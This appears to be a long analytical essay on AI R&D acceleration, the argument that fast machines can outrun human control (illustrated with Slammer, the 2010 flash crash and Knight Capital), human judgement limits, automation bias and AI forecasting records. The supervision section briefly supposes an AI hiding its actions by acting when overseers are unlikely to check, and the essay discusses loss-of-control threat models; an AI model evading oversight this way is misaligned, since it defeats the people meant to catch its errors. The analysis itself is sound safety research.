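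METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI.

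Training compute is only part of a company's compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. If that extra compute is counted separately, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli infers the purchase from Anthropic's incentives rather than its accounts. Separating AI from extra compute also affects Anthropic's safety policy, which has a warning threshold for progress at twice the earlier pace that applies only if AI, rather than extra compute, is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it.

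METR's staff saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would be the best evidence available on whether compute holds research back, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Doubling the pace of research also doesn't guarantee that it will keep accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that for progress to accelerate without more staff or compute, each one-point gain on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the increase per point has been 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, though they think it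 is rising.

### Proposed experiments

Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers. Those figures would replace the one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume. But staff, compute and help from AI have grown together, so even complete records wouldn't show what a company would have achieved with fewer chips.

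Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. A company could randomly assign different compute budgets to groups of its researchers and compare how much each group improves the software. To measure the elasticity, it would also have to vary how much help the groups get from AI. If extra help improved the results of groups with little compute almost as much as those of the others, compute would be a weak bottleneck. If it barely helped the groups with little compute, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate would be much more plausible.

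Other experiments could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, or change only the training data to find out how much of the recent progress came from data. Epoch AI also suggests using much more compute to repeat the comparison of old and new algorithms.

Checking an idea at frontier scale takes about as much compute as training a frontier model, so only a few companies could run the most informative tests. They would have to withhold chips from some of their own researchers while competing with other companies. Even then, a company might vary compute budgets only by a factor of ten, while millions of AI researchers would change the balance between labour and compute by a factor of thousands.

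## Incidents in which machines outran the people in charge

Company records can show how quickly AI improves, but not whether people would lose control if it improved faster. The claim that they would is the argument from loss of control through speed. Grace and colleagues set it out for AI Impacts in four steps:

1. Advanced AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
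2. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, so faster change leaves them with less control.
3. Events could become so fast that people play almost no part in them.
4. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

Concerns about the speed of AI can refer to four things. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace. Developers may release new AI systems faster than engineers released earlier technologies of similar importance. AI may also speed up the invention of other technologies, including weapons, and society may then change faster too. Past incidents are mainly evidence about the first, because many automated systems already act much faster than people.

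Grace and colleagues compare the problem to stopping a car. A driver going 30 metres per second who takes one second to react travels 30 metres before touching the brake, however good the brakes are. So both the time people take to react and the time their remedy takes to work matter.

Grace and colleagues also list five counterarguments. AI may not speed up progress much more than other technologies do. Deliberate steering may have little to do with whether civilisations survive. AI will probably also help people detect and respond to dangers faster. Anyone who predicts something as rare as the destruction of humanity should have strong evidence. And the argument applies to so many technologies that it may not help identify the dangerous ones.

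The fourth step looks the weakest. An airbag inflates before the driver understands there is a crash, and requiring the driver's approval first would make nobody safer. Machines can act well without people if someone has given them a good rule beforehand and the rule fits the situation.

### The Slammer worm, January 2003

Slightly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, a 376-byte worm called Slammer began spreading across the internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without any help from users, and Slammer did this through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and that the worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

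*Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), a longer article by the same researchers, explains why Slammer spread so fast. An earlier worm, Code Red, had to wait for a reply from each computer it contacted. Slammer fitted into a single packet of data and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average. After three minutes, the infected machines were probing a combined total of more than 55 million addresses a second. Growth then slowed because the worm had clogged the networks.

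This congestion caused most of the damage, since Slammer carried no instructions to steal or delete anything. Airlines cancelled flights, some Bank of America cash machines stopped working, and the emergency service's data-entry terminals failed in Bellevue, Washington.

Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion, but the worm had already infected at least 75,000 machines, almost every machine it could infect. Sixteen doublings turn one infected machine into more than 65,000. That takes 2 minutes and 16 seconds at Slammer's rate of 8.5 seconds per doubling, and would take almost ten hours at Code Red's rate of 37 minutes.

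Slammer spread too fast for anyone to stop, but so many machines were vulnerable because their owners had not installed a patch that Microsoft had already released. A security researcher had found the flaw six months earlier. More time to respond helps only if people use it. Code Red spread about a hundred times more slowly than Slammer, yet it infected more than 359,000 machines in a day.

### The flash crash, May 2010

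At 2:32 p.m. in New York on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, analyses the trading records and quotes the official report by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

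The company had set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Over the previous three days, traders had exchanged about 99 contracts a second. At that volume, the program would have sold about nine a second and finished in a little over two hours. But volume rose sharply, so the program sold faster, at 43 contracts a second, and sold about 35,000 in 13 and a half minutes.

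By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then halted trading for five seconds, during which traders could still place, change or cancel orders. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reported that trading resumed at a slightly higher price and that the price rose by more than 40 points, or about 4 per cent, in the next three minutes.

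The halt applied only to the E-mini, and some shares and investment funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 prices. By 3:08 most prices had recovered.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not change their pattern of trading as the price fell. Together with slower dealers of the same kind, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. The main cause seems to have been the size of that order combined with a rule that ignored the price, though speed made the fall more sudden.

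This doesn't rule out that the high-frequency traders made the crash worse, because a pattern that is harmless on a normal day could still deepen a crash, and the study does not separate cause from effect. The regulators also based part of their report on an early version of the same study, so the two accounts are not independent.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital handled about 10 per cent of trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012, a technician updating the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges missed one. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and certain new customer orders activated it. Knight had moved the function that counted completed trades out of that code in 2005, so the code kept sending orders after a customer's order had been filled.

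In the 45 minutes after trading opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. By the end, Knight held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

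Knight's staff had a warning 89 minutes before the market opened. From 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the old code by name. This gave them almost twice as much time before the opening as the incident itself lasted, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up but could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The old code on those servers then started sending orders as well.

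Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were building up, but had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit could have ended the incident almost at once.

The SEC concluded that, without proper controls, the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". This seems right, since a clerk making the same mistake by hand, at one trade every ten seconds, would have made only 270 bad trades in 45 minutes. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's account. The case was the SEC's first enforcement of its rule requiring firms to control such risks (SEC, 2013).

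### Price swings that last about a second

Some market events end before anyone can respond. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues argue that markets start to behave differently, not just faster, when people can no longer intervene. For an earlier preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), the team searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for extreme movements lasting less than 1.5 seconds. They report an abrupt change to trading by machines alone, with frequent crashes lasting less than 650 milliseconds and upward spikes lasting less than 950 milliseconds.

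A later study points to a simpler cause. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) counted every time a share's price moved more than 0.8 per cent in one direction, over more than ten trades, in under 1.5 seconds. In 100 heavily traded American shares, they found 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. One day in January 2021 accounted for 492 of them, mostly in American Airlines shares, when traders who had bet on falling prices rushed to buy shares back. Without that day, the 2021 total would still be 84 per cent higher than in 2014.

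Most events happened just after the main trading session opened or just after it closed, when few orders are waiting. A large buy order at such a time may use up all the shares on offer near the current price, and the next seller may want a much higher price. The gap between buying and selling prices had usually widened before an event began, and the largest price jumps tended to involve little trading. Henrichs and colleagues therefore think that a shortage of waiting orders mattered more than traders' reaction speed, and that a human trader could set off such an event as easily as a machine.

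Both explanations could be partly right. Algorithms handled about 92 per cent of American share trading by 2019, so computers probably made many of the cancellations that left the market thin. Henrichs and colleagues lacked the full order records needed to check this.

Each of these price jumps was over as soon as the price stopped moving in one direction, so no one had to stop it. Many prices stayed near their new level for at least the next few trades, and anyone who traded during a jump may have got a bad price. These events are good evidence that machines can act faster than people can supervise them, but weak evidence of serious danger.

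### Why these cases were not catastrophes

People remember and study these incidents because they were dramatic, so the cases don't show how often speed leads to a loss of control. Henrichs and colleagues did count every event of one kind, but most were minor.

All of the incidents ended within hours, and none came close to being a catastrophe. This was partly luck, since Slammer's author could have included instructions to destroy data. According to *Slammer Worm Dissection*, the effects would then probably have been far worse. The programs were also too simple to hide from their operators or work around a shutdown, so these cases provide little evidence about an AI that could do either.

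These incidents support the second and third steps of the argument, because people with the authority to act were sometimes too slow. They offer little support for the fourth, because markets recovered from the flash crash after an automatic trading halt.

### Decisions taken in advance

The five-second halt was possible because people at the exchange had set the rule beforehand. The rule paused trading when a chain of automatic orders was about to move the E-mini's price by more than six points. Five seconds was enough time for traders' computers to place new orders, though not for people to hold a meeting.

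Regulators extended the idea after the crash. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) describes later limits for the whole American stock market. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes near the end of the day, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Overnight, when fewer people are watching, trading in stock futures pauses for two minutes if prices move by more than 3.5 per cent in an hour, as CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* explains.

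These rules, known as circuit breakers, let people keep some control over events too fast for them to follow. But the designers have to foresee the kind of failure and connect the rule to something that can stop the machine. Knight had not connected its $2 million limit to anything that could do this.

Markets are also unusually easy to pause. Every order for an E-mini passes through one exchange, and a few seconds without trading do little harm. Stopping a hospital or a power grid would do more harm.

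The researchers who studied Slammer saw no way for human administrators to respond to a worm that fast, so they recommended automated defence, in which software detects an attack and responds without waiting for a person.

Slammer would have been easy for such software to block, because its traffic was distinctive and used a channel that few important services needed. If a worm used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking it could do more harm than the worm itself. Attacks can also be hard to detect. The researchers thought that if Slammer had stopped spreading after ten minutes, people might have taken hours or days to identify the attack. Automated defence could therefore make mistakes at machine speed, and may need its own circuit breaker.

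### Finding software flaws and fixing them

Defenders can also remove flaws before anyone attacks. AI can help find them faster, but each one it finds makes more work for people, who have to confirm that the flaw is real and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. Users then have to install the fix, and Slammer showed that many fail to do so.

If AI speeds up finding software flaws more than fixing them, a large backlog can build up. Suppose a software project used to receive ten reports a month and fix them all. If AI makes finding flaws ten times as fast and fixing them twice as fast, the project will receive 100 reports a month and fix 20, leaving 960 known flaws unfixed after a year. The flaws were there before anyone reported them, but attackers can use AI to find them too. The backlog might be temporary, since AI can also write repairs and will find fewer flaws once maintainers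 have fixed the easy ones.

### Defences that need factories or clinics

A company can copy a finished software patch to millions of machines almost immediately. A vaccine takes much longer to reach people because doctors must test it, factories must make each dose and clinics must give the injections. Amdahl's law implies that faster design can do little about these delays.

Suppose that infections with a new virus double every week, that designing a vaccine takes 30 days, and that testing, manufacturing and vaccination take another 100. If AI cuts the design time to one day, the total delay falls from 130 days to 101, and infections double about 14 times instead of 19. There would be far fewer infections, but because the other steps still take 100 days, the number would grow more than 20,000-fold if nothing else slowed the virus.

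Attackers also face physical delays, because they have to make a dangerous virus in a laboratory and AI cannot make cells grow much faster. But once a virus is loose it copies itself, while factories have to produce every dose of the vaccine. AI could therefore shorten the time available to respond even if it helped attackers and defenders equally with design.

Governments can strengthen their defences against disease by preparing before an outbreak, for example by storing masks and keeping spare vaccine factories ready. Like a trading circuit breaker, these defences have to be set up in advance, but they cost far more than a five-second halt in trading, and governments have to pay for them before they know which disease will come.

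## Experiments and forecasting records on human judgement

Governments that store masks or keep spare vaccine factories have to judge a danger before it arrives, as do the people who decide how quickly to build AI. Psychologists have measured several weaknesses that could distort such judgements, and past forecasts show how well people foresaw AI progress.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that a person can consciously take in and act on about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

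A good typist copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion bits per second, but almost none of that information affects what a person does.

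The figure of 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table runs from 5 bits per second for memorising strings of ones and zeros to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It gives 39 for speech, but *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimates 13 for English conversation, because a listener who follows the context can predict much of what comes next.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). But *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that he and a colleague object that the limit doesn't seem to apply to unconscious control of movement, which they say uses most of the nervous system. Their objection matters more to neuroscience than to AI risk, since people make decisions about technology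 consciously.

The rate also counts choices without measuring how good they are, which is a more serious problem. A chess grandmaster who spends 20 minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or 0.004 bits per second, but may have found a move that nobody else would. Calculated the same way as for the typist, a language model writing 750 tokens per second produces about 2,800 bits per second, but that doesn't make its decisions 280 times better than the typist's. Zheng and Meister expect machines to take over tasks such as driving, after which people should keep off the roads "just as snails should avoid the highways". They expect this because computing power doubles every two years, but that growth alone doesn't show that machines will drive well.

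Practice doesn't seem to raise the limit much, because even memory champions manage only 5 to 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister predict that brain implants wouldn't help healthy people either. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) notes that all existing estimates come from people doing a fixed task with their natural bodies, so the question is still partly open.

Better presentation should help most, since a decision may need only a few bits of information if someone has picked out the right ones. Knight Capital's staff received 97 emails about the old code before the market opened, and one clear alarm would have been more useful. A group can watch more things at once than one person, but its members then have to tell each other what they saw, which is limited by the speed of speech.

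### Exponential growth

People also tend to misjudge growth by a constant percentage because they imagine the same amount being added each day. Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias. *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment* includes a familiar puzzle about algae that double in area every day and cover a pond after 60 days. The pond is half covered on day 59. A week before it is fully covered, the algae occupy less than 1 per cent of it, and the owner might reasonably see no need to act quickly.

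In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) report an experiment from March 2020, during Switzerland's first coronavirus lockdown. They tested 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them studying science or mathematics. The students read about a country with 974 cases of a disease and answered a question about its spread without a calculator. Schonger and Sele randomly varied whether they described the growth as 26 per cent a day or as doubling every three days, which is almost the same rate. They also varied whether they asked how many cases there would be after 30 days or how long it would take to reach a million.

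| How the students saw the growth | What they had to estimate | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

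The first median is close to the answer this error would produce. Twenty-six per cent of 974 is 253, and adding 253 cases a day for 30 days gives a total of about 8,600. But the daily increase also grows by 26 per cent a day, so the outbreak passes 15,000 cases on day 12. Students who read about doublings did much better. Their median answer was still only a quarter of the true number, but that put them just two doublings, or about six days, behind.

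Asking for a time instead of a number seems to help even more, though 30 days is also an obvious round guess. Knowing about the bias did not protect the students from it. Mathematical education does not reliably protect people either, according to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*.

Brief instruction has had mixed results. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to recall the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Participants guessed too high for the early days and too low for the later ones, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent.

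In a second experiment, a three-sentence warning partly corrected the error. In a third, everyone learned that cases were doubling every three days, but some participants had to estimate the total at three-day intervals up to day 15, while the others estimated only the day-15 total. The first group's final estimates were 2.7 times as high as the second's, and its members were more willing to support a lockdown. Earlier researchers had usually found the bias hard to correct. Lammers and colleagues suspect that people paid more attention this time because the threat was personal.

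None of these experiments tested health ministries, where an official with a spreadsheet can work out 30 days of growth in seconds. The error should therefore matter most when nobody thinks to do the calculation, or when a leader trusts intuition over the staff who did it. The students also knew the growth rate and could assume that it would continue. Real outbreaks eventually slow down, and AI progress may too, but people can't work out when by arithmetic alone.

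### Large numbers of victims

People who know how large a danger is may still not care about it in proportion to its size. The classic study of this scope insensitivity is *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), by the economist William Desvousges and colleagues. They asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Different groups read that the ponds killed 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

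The questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Someone who cared about the species rather than individual birds could sensibly treat all three as small. The oil company Exxon paid for the research. It faced claims for environmental damage after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, so it had an interest in showing that such surveys were unreliable.

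Later studies were more mixed. In a 1997 review, the economist Richard Carson listed more than 30 surveys in which people offered more for larger benefits. Desvousges and two colleagues replied in 2012 that a detectable increase can still be far too small. So people's offers usually rise with scale, but much less than proportionally. Strict proportion would be unrealistic, because few people who offer $80 for 2,000 birds could afford $8,000 for 200,000.

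In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues avoided the problem of personal budgets by asking people to rate aid programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees. Participants rated a programme more highly when the refugee camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. They seem to have judged the programmes by the proportion of refugees saved rather than the number.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought that the step from 80 to 100 per cent was worse than the step from nothing to 80. About half did when reminded of the long-term consequences. Those who thought otherwise weren't necessarily wrong, since people may reasonably disagree about the value of future generations,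 but many had evidently not thought about the future until the researchers mentioned it.

Presentation helps here too, because people respond more to scale when they see a small and a large problem side by side than when they see only one. Averaging a group's views wouldn't help if everyone neglects scale in the same way. Institutions can avoid the problem by calculating. Regulators in several countries put a fixed value on each life saved, so a rule that saves 1,000 lives counts for ten times as much as one that saves 100.

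### Supervising machines

Many plans for safe AI rely on people to check what it does. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, makes this less reliable. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with the help of a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to report an event, the students using it noticed 59 per cent of such events, compared with 97 per cent for students without a computer. Many of the students with the computer also followed its advice when the gauges plainly showed it was wrong.

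Professionals make the same mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the supposed AI rating was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 per cent and 46 per cent correctly.

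A biased supervisor with a good machine can do better than a careful person alone. Suppose a computer misses 1 per cent of events, and the supervisor responds to everything it reports and notices 59 per cent of the events it misses. Together they overlook about 0.4 per cent of events, compared with 3 per cent for the students who worked without a computer. But this assumes the machine's errors are no harder to spot than other events, and an AI trying to hide something would choose moments when nobody was likely to check.

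In a later experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow bad advice, but no better at noticing what the computer had missed. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone. Holding people accountable for their accuracy reduced errors. Showing a supervisor the original evidence should also help if there is time to look at it, but there was no time in the incidents where trading programs and worms acted within seconds.

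### Do groups do better?

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues put 699 people into groups of two to five and set them tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and making moral judgements. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others. A single factor explained more than 40 per cent of the variation in performance, much as general intelligence does for individuals. This factor was only weakly related to the members' intelligence. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because women did better on the test of reading emotions.

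Critics doubt that groups have a general intelligence factor, and that any such factor is independent of their members' individual ability. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the published data in 2017 and found little support for a general factor. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three new studies in which the members' own intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues responded with data from 22 studies and more than 1,300 groups. They again found a general factor, and reported that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. The evidence for some general factor is now fairly good, though several of the researchers defending it are also the ones who discovered it. Researchers still disagree about how much a group's performance depends on its members' intelligence.

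A group can score well on such tasks and still share a bias. In a live experiment with more than 5,000 people, the average guess at the number of Roman emperors was 19.5, and the correct answer was 134. Stafford suggests in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* that everyone was relying on the few famous emperors they could remember. Averaging cancels errors only if some people guess too high and others too low. Discussion did help, because across the experiment's questions, averaging the answers that groups of five had agreed on was more accurate than averaging individual guesses. ScienceAlert reports that in a similar study, the best groups seem to have broken the problem into smaller parts.

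Discussion helps less when a bias affects what people want to do as well as what they believe. Four political scientists, including Joshua Kertzer and Carly Wayne, ran three large experiments on foreign-policy decisions. Groups were just as prone as individuals to biases that make conflict more likely, such as taking bigger risks after a setback. Neither having a leader nor having more diverse members made a significant difference. Wayne says in Harvard University's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups "as a panacea for improving decision-making".

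These were temporary groups of people with nothing at stake. A real institution has specialists, written procedures, computer models and time to correct mistakes, but also rivalries and careers to protect. Laboratory errors by individuals or small groups of strangers therefore don't establish that institutions fail, and we can learn how often they do only from the historical record.

### Forecasts of AI as a test of foresight

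Forecasting tournaments are closer to real decisions, because participants have weeks to think and can use any tools. American intelligence agencies sponsored one from 2011 to 2015, in which about an hour of training made forecasts roughly 10 per cent more accurate and teams beat individuals. The organisers called the best 2 per cent of participants superforecasters.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months in 2022. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. The median AI expert put it at 3 per cent, about eight times as high. Participants argued for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but the gap hardly narrowed. These forecasts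 are now dated, because the tournament ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. On average, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Later forecasts also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.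 Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

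Exponential growth bias may explain part of this record. Todd admits not fully appreciating that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark can be as big a step as one from 10 to 20. But Todd also knew that progress had sped up in 2024 and reasonably but wrongly doubted that the faster pace would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The forecasts were also not independent, because better models raise test scores and revenue together, so one surprise can look like several.

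Other records are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The same forecasters underestimated the result on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back after six years at a survey of 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones and judged their predictions about right. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected that AI would have had little effect on employment or economic output by now.

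Forecasters who underestimated the pace of AI did not necessarily underestimate its danger. A superforecaster who gave a low risk of extinction because advanced AI seemed a century away should now raise that estimate, but one who thought people would keep control of AI whenever it came has less reason to. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-term questions from its tournament and found no clear link between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks.

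### 2027 or 2040

Specialists still disagree about the pace. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group, which works at the AI Futures Project, shortened its forecasts slightly in August and changed them a great deal in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

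Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4 per cent. They deserve credit for saying so, but their new forecasts depend heavily on a result that surprised them. To get 1.7, they assume that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration at Anthropic. If it caused less than half, as Tadepalli argues, the figure falls below 1.5.

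*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Part of the 13-year gap arises because the forecasts are for different events, and AI could outdo every AI researcher long before robots could do all physical work. The two sides are closer on a question they both answered. Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself quickly with a fixed stock of chips and data. They also disagree about how well very capable AI would treat people, which forecasting dates cannot settle.

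Events may not quickly show whether Erdil or Kokotajlo judges better. Erdil gives an 80 per cent chance that no such explosion will happen before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives somewhat under 50 per cent. If none happens by then and Kokotajlo's figure is close to 50, the result will favour Erdil by only about 1.6 to 1.

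## The historical record of managing dangerous technology

People can misjudge how soon a technology will arrive and still handle it well when it does, and history shows how often they have. Some writers think, for different reasons, that societies cannot control technology once it becomes powerful enough.

### Three versions of the claim

The most common version of the argument is that technology advances faster than wisdom. Isaac Asimov wrote in 1988 that science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom, and many people have said the same since. The claim is hard to test directly because nobody knows how to measure wisdom. But historians can date a warning and the first serious action on it, and the time between them gives a rough idea of how far a society lagged behind.

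The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson argue in *Moral Enhancement* (2012) that human moral feelings evolved to suit life in groups of no more than about 150 people with only simple tools, which is how people lived for most of the past 150,000 years. People feel guilty about harm they cause directly, but much less about failing to help or about harm they cause along with many others. They care most about the near future and about those close to them. Climate change exposes all these weaknesses, because billions of people each add a tiny amount of carbon dioxide and most of the victims live far away or are not yet born.

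Savulescu and Persson expect voting to make things worse if voters share these biases. If 10,001 people choose between two policies, and each independently has a 51 per cent chance of picking the better one, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. That falls to about 2 per cent if each person's chance is 49 per cent.

They want researchers to look for drugs, genetic changes or devices that would strengthen moral motivation, alongside ordinary moral education. They admit that such methods may never work, and that the people developing them would have the same failings as everyone else. Two other philosophers, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, reply that people have already overcome evolved moral limits by ordinary means, for example when they abolished slavery.

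In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one by luck rather than careful policy.

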